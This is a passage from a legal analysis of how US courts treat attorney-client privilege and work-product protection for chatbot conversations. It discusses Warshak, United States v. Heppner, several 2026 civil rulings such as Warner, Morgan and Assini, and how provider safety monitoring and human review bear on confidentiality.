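*United States v. Warshak* (2010) is the most helpful precedent for people who use outside technology companies, although it did not decide a claim of privilege. The appeals court held that investigators violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches when they obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's e-mails from his internet provider, NuVox, without a warrant. It did not overturn his convictions on that ground, because the agents had relied in good faith on a federal statute that appeared to allow what they did.

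The court rejected the government's argument that Warshak could not expect privacy because NuVox's contract allowed it to access subscribers' information to run and protect its service. It reasoned that telephone callers had a reasonable expectation of privacy even though operators had long been able to listen in. At the time of the Supreme Court's main ruling on telephone privacy, phone companies could also lawfully monitor some calls to protect themselves against improper use. The judges added that hotel guests keep that expectation even though maids enter their rooms to change the towels.

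The court said a contract might end the expectation of privacy if the provider announced an intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" messages, which NuVox had not done. It also distinguished a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that people have no such expectation in their bank records. A bank receives a customer's information to use in its own business, whereas NuVox only carried messages to somebody else.

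Lawyers can still use *United States v. Warshak* in a privilege dispute, because Bernstein saw a close correlation between a reasonable expectation of privacy and a reasonable belief that a conversation with a lawyer is confidential. But the two are not identical, so a court could require the police to get a warrant for a chatbot conversation and then find that the conversation was never privileged.

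### Files behind a shared link

In *Harleysville Insurance Company v. Holding Funeral Home, Inc* (Jones, 2017), a federal judge in Virginia had to decide whether an insurer had lost its privilege by leaving files on the internet. An investigator had put a video of a burned-down funeral home in a folder on Box, a file-sharing service, and e-mailed the link to an insurance-crime organisation. Seven months later he put the insurer's whole claims file in the same folder for the insurer's lawyers, not realising that the old link still worked. The funeral home's lawyers obtained the e-mail by subpoena, opened the link and downloaded everything.

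A magistrate judge found that the insurer had waived the privilege, comparing its conduct to leaving a legal file on a bench (ABA Journal, *Open link to file-sharing site was like leaving legal file*). Jones reversed her and thought a briefcase buried somewhere in a large park was a better comparison. The folder had no password, but search engines could not find it, and its address contained 32 random characters. Each character had 36 possibilities, giving about 6.3 × 10⁴⁹ possible addresses, so the link worked like a password.

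Jones applied Virginia's test for accidental disclosure, weighing the insurer's precautions, how quickly it acted and how far the files had spread. The investigator had believed that the folder was secure and the old link had expired, and the insurer's lawyers asked for the file to be destroyed within days of discovering the problem. Jones criticised the other side's lawyers for reading and keeping documents clearly marked as privileged.

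The decision helps a lawyer who accidentally exposes a chatbot conversation through a sharing link, if the address is hard to guess and search engines cannot find the page. It is less useful for ordinary prompts, because users send those to the provider on purpose. But when Jones considered how far the disclosure had spread, he counted only the opposing lawyers and not Box, which had held the files throughout.

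### People who help the lawyer

A client can speak through an interpreter without losing the privilege. In *United States v. Kovel*, the appeals court treated the client's accountant like an interpreter, because accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers. An accountant's presence does not end the privilege if it is necessary, or at least highly useful, for the lawyer and client to consult effectively. This exception applies only if the client is seeking the lawyer's advice rather than the accountant's.

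The same court narrowed the exception in *United States v. Ackert* (1999), holding that a company's lawyer's conversations with an investment banker to learn more about a transaction were not privileged. As Pooler later put the rule, involving a third party does not defeat privilege if the purpose is to help lawyer and client understand each other, but it is not enough that the third party has information the lawyer needs.

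The officers in *Asia Global* made a similar claim, saying they had sent their lawyers' e-mails to the consultant because they needed her help to get information for their defence. Bernstein rejected it because the consultant worked for the company, their likely opponent, and the information was in the company's own records.

A chatbot fits this exception best when a lawyer has it translate a client's foreign-language messages or turn a client's bank records into a table. It fits less well when the lawyer asks it for new information about the law or the facts, because that resembles the banker's role in *Ackert*.

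Even if the exception covers the model's work, it may not cover safety monitoring. A reviewer who reads the defence lawyer's flagged prompt is checking for computer misuse and contributes nothing to the client's defence. The provider could argue that it cannot safely offer the model without such checks, so the checks are part of the service the lawyer needs. These decisions do not settle the question, because none concerned a helper whose employer separately inspected the work for its own purposes.

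### Statutes on electronic communication

Under California Evidence Code section 917(b), quoted in *Holmes*, a privileged communication does not lose its protection solely because it is electronic, or because people "involved in the delivery, facilitation, or storage" of it may have access to its content. New York's CPLR 4548 is similar but narrower, because it refers to people "necessary for" delivery or facilitation and does not mention storage.

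An engineer who keeps a provider's servers running is involved in storing the conversation, so the California text easily covers that role. A safety reviewer is harder to include, because the conversation could be delivered and stored just as well without one. New York's word "necessary" makes this even harder, although a provider could argue that it would not run the service without safety checks.

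Both statutes also apply only if the communication was privileged in the first place. A court cannot treat electronic transmission as the sole reason for ending the privilege, but it can still rely on something else, such as a warning the client ignored. Under section 952 of California's code, a communication is confidential only if the client used a method that "so far as the client is aware" reveals the information only to people who need it for the consultation or its transmission. Section 917(b) did not help Holmes because she knew that her employer might look at her messages.

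Under the federal wiretapping law, 18 U.S.C. § 2517(4), an otherwise privileged communication keeps its privilege when someone intercepts it, lawfully or not. This protects a client whose private call to a lawyer ends up on a police wiretap. It offers little to someone like Rodriguez, whose call was never privileged because he knew about the recording. It is also doubtful that an AI company "intercepts" a prompt by scanning text that a user has sent to the company's model.

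The state statutes do not bind a federal court applying federal privilege law, as it would in a federal prosecution. Bernstein applied federal law in *Asia Global* and cited the New York and California statutes only to support the general view that unencrypted e-mail can be confidential. If the charges in the computer-crime case are federal, the defence lawyer could cite the statutes in the same way.

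### Notice and actual monitoring

The client's knowledge mattered in both *Mejia* and *Holmes*. In *Mejia*, Rodriguez did not deny knowing that the jail recorded calls. In another case, the New York Court of Appeals described a jail that told inmates about recording in the inmate handbook, on signs beside the telephones and in a message before every call. Chatbot users get much less notice. Most have probably accepted the provider's terms without reading them, and they could argue, as Stengart did, that general wording did not warn them.

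Specific warnings weaken that argument. OpenAI asks users to leave out sensitive information they would not want reviewed, which is fairly close to the postcard warning in Holmes's handbook. Lawyers would also find it harder than their clients to plead ignorance, because professional rules require lawyers to consider a tool's safeguards.

Courts disagree about whether a provider's reserved right to read messages matters if nobody uses it. Under the reasoning in *Holmes*, a clear warning could be enough to defeat privilege. Under *Gollersrud*, an opponent would need to show more than that staff might read the messages, and would have to prove an actual disclosure to establish a later waiver. A log of human access, such as the one Anthropic keeps for its newest models, could then be important evidence.

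### Machine and human reading

Of these authorities, the prison cases come closest to deciding whether a machine counts as a third party. The court in Pooler treated the recording as equivalent to a listener and did not consider whether an officer was on the line at the time. An opponent can therefore argue that a classifier's scan is enough to count as a third party listening, especially since every request is actually scanned, not just subject to a right to scan.

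That argument leaves out the recorder's purpose, which was to make a complete copy that prison staff could play and pass to prosecutors. A classifier that scores a prompt and keeps no text produces no copy for anyone to read. It is more like an e-mail spam filter, and lawyers and clients exchange privileged e-mail through such filters every day. The comparison with *Mejia* is stronger when the provider stores the whole conversation for 30 days, and stronger still when an employee opens it.

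A court could reasonably find that automatic scoring causes no loss of confidentiality but that human review poses a serious problem. It would then have to decide whether privilege can depend on a flag that the user could not predict. A lawyer who sends two similar prompts on the same day should be able to know whether both are privileged, but under this approach the answer might depend on which one an employee read.

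### The provider's purpose and role

The telephone companies' practice described in *Warshak* is a good precedent for monitoring that protects a service from misuse. But AI providers also look for users who may harm other people, and they can report those users to the police. To that extent their monitoring resembles a prison's. Consumer services that let staff read conversations to improve their models are in a weaker position still, because the provider is using the client's information for its own business, as the bank did in the 1976 case.

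The comparison with e-mail also fails because NuVox carried Warshak's messages to other people, whereas a prompt goes to the provider's own model, which has to process its content to answer. An opponent will say that this makes the provider the recipient. A lawyer can answer that the software processes the text on the lawyer's behalf and returns it to the lawyer, much as an online word processor does when it checks grammar. That answer is less convincing for a client who uses a chatbot alone, because no lawyer is sending or receiving the text.

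### Available alternatives

Pooler's reasoning in *Mejia* would weigh heavily against privilege if a law firm put a client's story into a free chatbot when it could have bought a service with zero data retention, and equally if a defendant confided in a chatbot when a private call to a lawyer was available. The Oregon court was much less willing to require a client to use the most private channel, partly because the proposed alternative, personal e-mail, could also be monitored.

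Alternatives can also be lower in quality. When Anthropic introduced its storage rule in June 2026, a firm that insisted on ZDR had to use an older Claude model. Rodriguez could have told his lawyer the same thing on an unmonitored line, but a defence lawyer who needs the strongest model to understand malicious code may have no equivalent private option. *Mejia* does not settle whether she must accept a weaker model to keep her client's privilege.

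## United States v. Heppner and the dispute over its reasoning

On 17 February 2026, Judge Rakoff published his reasons for ruling from the bench a week earlier that prosecutors could read what Bradley Heppner had written with Claude. He believed no American court had decided the question before. Heppner had chaired GWG Holdings, a publicly traded company, and prosecutors accused him of defrauding its investors of more than $150 million.

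### The documents

In 2025 Heppner received a subpoena from a grand jury, the body that decides whether to bring federal charges, and learned that he was the target of the investigation. He then used Claude to write reports on his defence strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the reports with them.

When the FBI arrested Heppner in early November, agents searched his home and took documents and electronic devices. His lawyers told prosecutors that about 31 of the documents recorded exchanges with Claude, and claimed privilege over them. The prosecutors agreed not to read those documents until the judge ruled. The government therefore got the exchanges from Heppner's home, and nothing in the opinion suggests that Anthropic disclosed them or that its employees read them.

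The defence argued that Heppner had put information from his lawyers into Claude, created the reports to talk to his lawyers, and then shared the reports with them. But the lawyers conceded that they "did not direct" him to use Claude, which weakened his claims to both privilege and work-product protection.

Prosecutors filed their motion on 6 February and Rakoff granted it four days later. Three Milbank lawyers note in *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that he rejected the privilege claim before the defence could file an opposing brief.

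### Why the exchanges were not privileged

Attorney-client privilege requires a confidential communication between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" of these elements.

Rakoff first considered the parties to the communication. Claude is not a lawyer, and a discussion of a legal problem between two non-lawyers is not privileged. He wrote that this alone defeated the privilege claim. Some commentators had argued that entering a prompt is more like typing into an online word processor than having a conversation. Rakoff answered that using a word processor does not make a text privileged either, and that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline.

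That answer works for a text the client writes for himself, but less well for one he writes for his lawyer, since such notes can be privileged whether he uses a pen or a word processor. To reject Heppner's claim on this ground, Rakoff had to treat the prompts as messages to Claude rather than drafts of messages to counsel.

Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was perhaps a closer question. Because the lawyers had not directed the work, he asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, and gave no weight to the fact that Heppner later shared the results with counsel. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one. This reply is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted months earlier, because people often seek advice from sources that disclaim giving it. But even if he wanted legal advice from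 Claude, he would still have been asking a non-lawyer.

### The privacy policy

To decide whether the exchanges were confidential, Rakoff looked at Anthropic's privacy policy of 19 February 2025. He read it as notice to users that Anthropic collects their prompts and Claude's answers, uses them to train Claude, and may disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". Anthropic could also disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation without a subpoena. He added that another judge in his district had recently found that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats that they voluntarily disclose to an AI platform and that the platform keeps in the normal course of business. Citing *Mejia*, the case about recorded jail calls, he concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality.

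Rakoff relied on the provider's collection of users' text, its use of that text for training and its right to disclose it. He did not mention classifiers, flags or human reviewers, so the decision does not hold that safety monitoring destroys privilege. His reasoning could still apply to some monitoring, depending on what the provider does with the text.

Monitoring often involves collection, because a provider has to store requests to look for patterns across them. But e-mail companies store text too, so collection alone is unlikely to be enough to defeat confidentiality. Training is a more serious problem because Anthropic's policy lets it train its safety team's models on flagged conversations, so a flag could bring a conversation within the court's reasoning about training.

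A provider's right to disclose conversations is probably the greatest difficulty for a monitored user. Rakoff gave weight to Anthropic's freedom to disclose data without a subpoena, and a provider that finds a dangerous conversation may want to use that freedom to call the police. He did not ask whether Anthropic had used it in Heppner's case. An opponent who followed this approach could rely on the written terms without showing that a classifier had flagged anything.

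This reasoning covers most current consumer accounts. It hardly applies to a classifier that scores a prompt under zero data retention (ZDR), because the provider does not train on the prompt and has no stored text to disclose. A business account with a 30-day safety log is harder to classify. The contract may forbid training, but the provider still holds a copy that its staff can sometimes read, and the outcome would probably depend on how widely the contract lets the provider share that copy.

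It is also uncertain whether Rakoff considered the right contract. According to Bloomberg Government, prosecutors quoted Anthropic's consumer policy without documentary evidence that it governed Heppner's account. People can use the same model under consumer or enterprise terms, so a party claiming privilege may have to prove at short notice which contract applied. A product's name does not reliably show which terms apply. The Milbank lawyers say consumer privacy terms can govern products marketed for professional use, including ChatGPT Pro.

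### Footnote 3

At the hearing, Heppner's lawyers mentioned in passing that the documents included information they had given him. Rakoff wrote in his third footnote that even if some of that information was privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by telling any other outsider. Rakoff also cited the privacy policy as a reason.

The footnote goes further than the main text. In the main text, Rakoff said the exchanges lacked confidentiality "not merely because" Heppner had used a third party's platform but also because of the policy, so a user with a better contract can argue that this reasoning does not apply to them. Under the footnote, sharing the information with the company is enough to waive privilege. If a later judge took that literally, even a law firm with ZDR could lose privilege in whatever it typed.

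There are good reasons not to read it so strictly. The lawyers had barely raised the point, and Rakoff had already found that the documents were not privileged. He also did not discuss how lawyers and clients ordinarily send privileged material through other companies' systems.

The law firm Steptoe's note *Public AI Use Not Privileged* points out that the decision does not address how far the waiver extends. Prosecutors might argue that the waiver covers the lawyers' original advice on the same subjects as well as what Heppner typed. The *von Bulow* decision, from the appeals court above Rakoff, favours the narrower answer because it limited the waiver in that case to the conversations disclosed in the lawyer's book.

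### The work-product ruling

Rakoff assumed that Heppner had prepared the reports in anticipation of litigation, but still refused to protect them as work product. In Rakoff's circuit, the group of federal courts under the same appeals court, the doctrine covers material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel", and Heppner had acted on his own. The reports also did not reveal his lawyers' thinking. The lawyers conceded that the reports later affected their strategy but did not reflect it when Heppner prepared them.

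Rakoff held that the documents never qualified for protection, though some commentators describe this as a waiver. The difference matters for a defence lawyer who writes her own prompts, because a ruling that using Claude waives work-product protection would directly threaten protection for her own analysis. A ruling that a client's independent research does not qualify would not affect that analysis.

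The defence also cited the criminal procedure rule that lets defendants withhold from pretrial discovery papers they make while preparing a defence. Rakoff found the rule irrelevant because it does not stop prosecutors from reading papers seized in a search, and the FBI had seized these under a warrant that nobody challenged.

The defence's other authority was *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 decision by a magistrate judge in the same district. It protected a plaintiff's communications without requiring proof that a lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff disagreed because, in his view, the doctrine exists to give lawyers a private space to think.

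Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded a company that makes AI for courts, criticised this part of the ruling in the *Sedona Conference Journal*. They argued that *Shih* applied the federal civil rule, which expressly covers material prepared by a party. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) reply in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* that, in a criminal case, appeals court decisions more than twenty years old bound Rakoff to the narrower test. This is a good defence of the outcome for Heppner, but it does not justify using the same test in a civil suit, where the text of the rule favours McCormack and Klapper.

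### Criticism of the confidentiality ground

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Lawfare, 2026), Curl and Kshirsagar accept that Heppner had to lose. If he had searched Google for securities-fraud defences and given his lawyer the results, those results would not have been privileged, and neither would a conversation with a knowledgeable friend who was not a lawyer. In their view, Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Heppner had not been communicating with counsel.

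Curl and Kshirsagar also say that Heppner would probably have lost if he had written the same material on a legal pad and the FBI had seized it before he gave it to his lawyer. This example is less convincing, because Rakoff's only reason for distinguishing Heppner's documents from a client's private notes to a lawyer was that Heppner had first shared them with Claude. If the legal pad would have been privileged, confidentiality matters more to the case than they suggest.

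They object mainly to the use of the privacy policy. Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and many legal technology companies have similar terms, so the same reasoning could remove privilege from almost anything a client drafts or stores online. Steptoe also finds the ruling hard to reconcile with the privilege that courts allow for messages on outside companies' e-mail servers. Curl and Kshirsagar add a 2024 decision by the appeals court above Rakoff, which held that Google's terms of service did not extinguish a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his e-mail as against the government. Like *Warshak*, that decision concerned privacy and not privilege. But Rakoff did not discuss the decision, even though he framed his own test as one of reasonable expectation.

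The comparison with e-mail has limits. Bloomberg Government notes that the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute, restricts civil subpoenas for e-mail and requires the government to get a warrant or court order, but probably does not cover consumer chatbots. The article also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve broad discretion to disclose consumer chats. A judge could therefore protect e-mail and still find that a consumer chatbot was not confidential. That distinction would be much harder to draw for an AI tool inside an office suite, under the same contract as the firm's e-mail.

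Curl and Kshirsagar also find the opinion inconsistent. Rakoff treated Claude as software when he said it could not have a trusting relationship with a user, but as a third party when he said Heppner had shared secrets with it. He could avoid the inconsistency by saying that Anthropic was the third party all along. But he would then need to explain why Anthropic's access to text matters more than that of other cloud companies, such as Microsoft.

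They also worry about cost. A client who can pay for human help can keep the privilege, but a legal interpreter costs $50 to $150 an hour and a forensic accountant $300 to $500. They overstate what Rakoff decided when they suggest that a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege under the ruling. That defendant would be communicating with a lawyer to get legal advice, and translation is the standard example of outside help that preserves privilege. Only the confidentiality ground could defeat the claim, but the example shows how broadly courts could deny privilege if they applied that ground mechanically.

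They would have courts focus on what the client did rather than on the provider's terms. A judge would ask whether the client prepared the material for counsel, whether it reveals privileged communications and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The terms would surely remain relevant to the last question, since someone who ignores a clear warning has taken less care than someone who buys a confidential service, but they would not settle the matter alone.

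### Whether a model is an interlocutor

McCormack and Klapper argue that Rakoff mistook a computational tool for a participant in a conversation. They would first ask whether the information was privileged and then whether using the tool waived the privilege. In their view, disclosure to a third party should cause waiver only if it creates one of the risks the waiver rule exists to address: that the recipient will testify about the secret, be forced to produce it or choose to reveal it. They say Claude cannot do these things.

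Langan and colleagues defend the result partly by pointing to the risk of training models on users' prompts. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and a January 2026 study extracted substantial portions of copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other commercial models. If a provider trains on a client's prompt, an unusual combination of names and events from it could in theory appear in a later model's answer to a stranger. The three lawyers doubt that anyone has shown the same risk from product improvement at an ordinary cloud company. They add that a chatbot with memory across sessions might repeat what a user told it earlier, and that chatbots compose new replies, unlike software that only stores or sends text.

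The training argument has some force for consumer accounts, but it is narrow. A book that may appear many times in the training data is much easier to extract than a prompt that appears once. Langan and colleagues themselves call the risk theoretical and accept that it may be small enough to be reasonable. The argument also does not apply to an account whose contract rules out training.

Even if the model is a tool, Anthropic still runs it, and Anthropic can receive a subpoena, its employees can testify, and it can decide to report a user. The same is true of an e-mail company, so the possibility alone cannot be enough to end privilege. But human review makes the possibility more concrete, because an employee who reads a flagged conversation may remember it and could be called as a witness. McCormack and Klapper say the waiver rule exists to address this kind of risk. Their test therefore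 protects a prompt well if a classifier scores and discards it, but much less if a reviewer has opened it.

### What the case left open

DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads the decision narrowly, as covering documents that a non-lawyer prepared with a public tool that disclaimed privacy. Shaw (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, lists several questions that it did not settle:

- whether a lawyer's own use of AI to prepare a case keeps its protection;
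- whether a client can claim protection for work done with AI at a lawyer's direction;
- whether a non-public tool would change the result;
- how another provider's privacy policy would affect confidentiality.

A lawyer's direction would help most in answering the objection that Heppner consulted a non-lawyer for his own purposes, because Rakoff left room for an argument based on *Kovel*. Bloomberg Law expects courts to ask whether the direction was genuine, documented and meaningful, and to disregard labels that a lawyer adds afterwards. The Milbank lawyers recommend that counsel give the client a written instruction, choose which documents the client may analyse with the tool and collect all the results.

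If a lawyer tells a client to put her story into a free chatbot, the lawyer's direction does not make the conversation confidential. Prosecutors can still cite the chatbot's privacy policy, and the lawyer may have made matters worse by recommending that service. The lawyer needs to direct the work and also provide an account that suitably protects confidentiality.

Much of the reasoning against Heppner does not apply when lawyers write the prompts. The defence lawyer in the computer-crime case already has a privileged conversation with her client, and she is analysing it to advise him. Her questions to the model are also work product, even under the narrowest test, because counsel prepared them. An opponent would have to rely on the confidentiality ground and footnote 3. Bloomberg Government's *Client's AI Chats Aren't Privileged. What's the Rule for Counsel?* warns that a lawyer who carelessly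 loses these protections could lose both the criminal case and a malpractice suit by the client.

Bloomberg Government considers enterprise services confidential enough that using them would not count as disclosure to a third party under *Heppner*. That is a reasonable prediction, but Rakoff did not examine an enterprise contract, and footnote 3, read literally, supports the opposite conclusion. Even if the service were fully confidential, a chatbot is not a lawyer, so an employee who asks the company's AI model whether a payment is legal, without any lawyer's involvement, could still fail to establish privilege.

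The Milbank lawyers suggest that companies set up such a tool as an agent of their own legal department. Lawyers would control it and receive summaries of employees' legal questions for follow-up. They also want a contract that bars training, promises confidentiality, provides ZDR and requires the provider to give notice of any legal demand for the data. Even with ZDR, the company may keep its own chat history, which an opponent can request. They give the example of deleting chats after 21 days unless the employee is under an order to preserve evidence.

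If an executive under investigation uses her employer's enterprise chatbot to prepare for meetings with her personal lawyer, the company controls the data and any privilege in it, and may give the exchanges to a regulator. If she uses a consumer account, she is in much the same position as Heppner. Her personal lawyer can avoid both problems by setting up a separate enterprise account for her case, though no court had tested that arrangement when the Milbank lawyers proposed it.

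### The planned appeal and later rulings

A jury convicted Heppner in May 2026, after a three-week trial, of securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy and making false statements to auditors, according to *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. The privilege ruling had not settled whether prosecutors could show the jury the Claude documents. Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* (2026) reported that Rakoff had suggested at the February hearing that using them at trial could be problematic.

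The judge was due to sentence Heppner on 21 October but postponed the hearing without setting a new date. Heppner had changed lawyers and reportedly planned to appeal, according to Kelly (2026), in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*. Federal defendants ordinarily have to wait until after sentencing to appeal a ruling of this kind, so the delay also postpones any review of the privilege decision. Even then, the appeals court could uphold the decision because Claude is not a lawyer, without addressing privacy policies. It could also find that any mistake in the decision made no difference to the verdict.

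Until an appeals court rules, other judges are free to disagree with Rakoff, just as he was free to disagree with *Shih*. By mid-June 2026, Langan and colleagues had counted three federal rulings on whether litigants lose protection by using AI tools. Only *Heppner* decided a claim of attorney-client privilege. *Warner* and a Colorado case, *Morgan v. V2X*, concerned the work product of people who had no lawyer. None of the three decided whether a client's exchanges with an enterprise tool are privileged.

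## Work product and protective orders

Work-product protection exists to stop one side from using the other side's preparation for trial. Showing a draft to a neutral outsider does little to undermine that purpose. Courts therefore find waiver only if the holder disclosed the material to an adversary, or disclosed it in circumstances that made an adversary substantially more likely to obtain it.

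An AI provider is rarely the user's opponent in court, though it would be if someone used ChatGPT to prepare a suit against OpenAI. Between February and June 2026, judges in four civil cases, in Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York, accepted that work-product protection can cover a party's own work with a chatbot. Where the other side had demanded the prompts, it got few or none of them.

### Four civil rulings

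The earliest decision was *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Sohyon Warner used ChatGPT while representing herself in her suit against Gilbarco, after her lawyers had withdrawn. The company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Anthony Patti, a magistrate judge (a federal judge who often handles disputes before trial), rejected the demand. He held that Rule 26(b)(3) protects what a party prepares for litigation, and that Warner had not waived that protection by using ChatGPT. He described ChatGPT and similar software as "tools, not persons", and added that this was so even if human administrators worked behind the scenes.

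Those administrators do the safety monitoring, but Patti mentioned them in only half a sentence. His discussion of waiver was also only an alternative ground for the ruling. He had already rejected the demand because Gilbarco filed it 18 days after the discovery deadline and because he thought the material was irrelevant or not worth the trouble of producing. But he did accept Warner's argument that Gilbarco's theory would destroy work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment.

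Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado gave much fuller reasons in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). Archie Morgan, who also had no lawyer, was suing V2X for employment discrimination. V2X asked which AI tool he was using, and he replied that even the name was work product.

Dominguez Braswell held that Rule 26(b)(3) protects people who represent themselves. The rule covers material that a party prepares, and its drafters amended it in 1970 because some courts had been protecting only lawyers' work. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case, outside the civil rule, and the defendant had acted apart from his lawyers. That separation cannot arise when someone has no lawyer and is both party and advocate.

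She accepted that public chatbots collect users' data for training and other purposes, but thought it highly unlikely that an adversary would get the text "absent some legal process to compel it". She drew on *Warshak*, the e-mail search case, and on a later Supreme Court decision about privacy in information held by third parties. She also thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots than for e-mail, because many chatbots simulate empathy and invite users to confide in them. That explains why people sincerely expect privacy, but it is weaker evidence that the expectation is reasonable, since the research she cited found that people often do not understand what happens to the information they share.

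Morgan still had to identify the AI tool he used. He had not explained how its name would reveal his strategy, and V2X was entitled to know where its confidential documents had gone.

The exception for legal process looks large, since an opponent can subpoena the provider. The plaintiffs tried this in *Assini v Hayward* (2026), a case in the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County, which is a trial court. John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer in a dispute over a lending company, had used ChatGPT. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers used for anything he had filed or sent them, and for every prompt that mentioned them, the company or the case.

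New York protects material that a party prepares solely in anticipation of litigation, with a substantial-need exception similar to the federal one. Judge Rhonda Fischer found *Morgan* persuasive and quashed the subpoena. Work-product protection can therefore block the legal process that Dominguez Braswell saw as the main way material would reach an adversary, provided the user learns of the subpoena in time to object. Fischer did not go through the prompts or explain how Recchio had met the "solely" requirement. A later court might examine that requirement more closely, because one ChatGPT account can hold legal drafts, business letters and holiday plans.

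In a Texas case, Kris Tate, the principal of Tate Group Automotive, had lawyers and used ChatGPT to work through the company's dispute with Legacy Automotive Capital. *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) explains that Legacy's side argued that a non-lawyer's chats cannot be work product, and that using the tool waived any protection they might have had. Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read the conversations privately. He ordered Tate Group to produce a handful of pages from one document and let it withhold the rest.

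Dorfman relied on a Texas rule that protects material prepared, and mental impressions developed, "by or for a party". He followed *Warner* and *Morgan* on waiver. Tate's position was close to Heppner's, since both used a chatbot without direction from their lawyers. ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, attributes the different result to the word "party" in the Texas rule. In ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026), Kelly Twigger calls that language an outlier and warns lawyers not to rely on the case elsewhere.

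Schwegmann and Barnes (2026), in *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect*, point out that the text of the federal civil rule is nearly the same, so a federal judge in a civil case could follow Dorfman without stretching it. Twigger's caution is still sensible, because when she wrote in June no federal court had protected a represented party who used AI without a lawyer's instruction. Dorfman's decision is also only a minute entry, a short ruling that the parties can ask him to reconsider by formal motion.

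### Material outside the protection

A Massachusetts judge took a narrower view on 16 June in *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, where the plaintiff's romantic partner had asked AI programs for legal help with the case. The judge found the situation closer to *Heppner* and refused to protect the questions or the answers "unless performed at the direction of counsel" (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2026). According to *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (Costello and Tierney, 2026), the opinion suggests, without deciding, that a party's own chats might not be protected either.

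*Shealy* and *Heppner* both concern whether material qualifies as work product, although Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) presents *Heppner* as a ruling on waiver. None of the rulings described here holds that typing existing work product into a chatbot waives its protection.

Another limit applies to testifying experts. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* describes *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, in which the court ordered a party to produce the prompts its expert had used to narrow a large set of documents to the ones she worked with. The court treated this narrowing as part of her method, which the other side may examine. In December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported a district judge's ruling that such prompts form part of the basis for an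 expert's opinions, even when her team wrote them. Nobody in that case had kept a complete record of the prompts. A service that stores no prompts can therefore cause trouble for a testifying expert unless the expert's team saves its own copy.

### When the government is the adversary

None of the four judges discussed classifiers, flags or human review, but the adversary test is fairly easy to apply to these in a private lawsuit. A classifier sends its score to the provider, and a reviewer reads the text on the provider's behalf, so neither makes the opposing party much more likely to obtain the text. An OpenAI employee who read one of Recchio's chats would have no obvious reason to send it to the people suing him. Storage matters mostly because it leaves something to subpoena, and Recchio defeated the subpoena. Monitoring that seriously weakens a privilege claim may therefore have no effect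 on a work-product claim.

In a criminal case the adversary is the government, and a provider may send it a conversation without being asked. *In re Columbia/HCA*, a 2002 appeals court decision that Patti cited, involved a hospital company that gave internal audits to the Justice Department while under investigation. The court held that the company had waived work-product protection, even though the department had agreed to keep the audits confidential.

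Unlike that company, which chose to hand its audits to investigators, a lawyer whose provider calls the police did not choose to give them the prompt. Prosecutors would therefore have to argue that typing the prompt made their access to it substantially more likely. The dispute will mostly concern lawyers' own prompts or work that lawyers request, because under *Heppner* a defendant's independent chats do not qualify for protection.

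The likelihood of a report depends heavily on the subject. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier flags 0.2% of prompts, staff read 10% of those, and they report 1% of what they read. The chance that a given prompt reaches the police is two in a million. For a lawyer who sends 500 prompts about a case, the chance that any of them is reported is about 0.1%, which a court is unlikely to call substantial.

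The risk is different for the defence lawyer in the computer-crime case. If the classifier flags a fifth of her prompts because they contain malicious code, the same assumptions give a risk of one in 5,000 for each prompt and nearly 10% over 500 prompts. That is probably too high, since a reviewer who sees the indictment and the lawyer's questions should recognise defence work each time. Still, a court could not settle the matter with an average for all users, because the risk depends on what a user's prompts contain.

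Under the adversary test, showing a trial memo to a consultant or a copy shop employee does not waive work product protection merely because that person could report its contents. An AI provider's reserved power to disclose should not waive the protection by itself either.

Prosecutors could reply that a copying shop does not search its customers' papers for signs of crime. Their argument would be stronger if the provider had announced that it reports a particular kind of content and the lawyer then typed it. If the provider reports only threats of future harm, a client's stated plan to hurt a witness might fall within the policy, but an account of last year's break-in probably would not. Zero data retention (ZDR) also helps the lawyer, since staff cannot normally read or forward text that the provider has not kept.

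The possibility of a report probably does not waive work-product protection for ordinary defence work, but no judge in these four cases had to decide that. The same uncertainty arises when a regulator brings a civil suit. Rule 26(b)(3) would cover the defendant's own preparation, but the opponent would again be a government body that might receive data from the provider.

### Confidential documents from the other side

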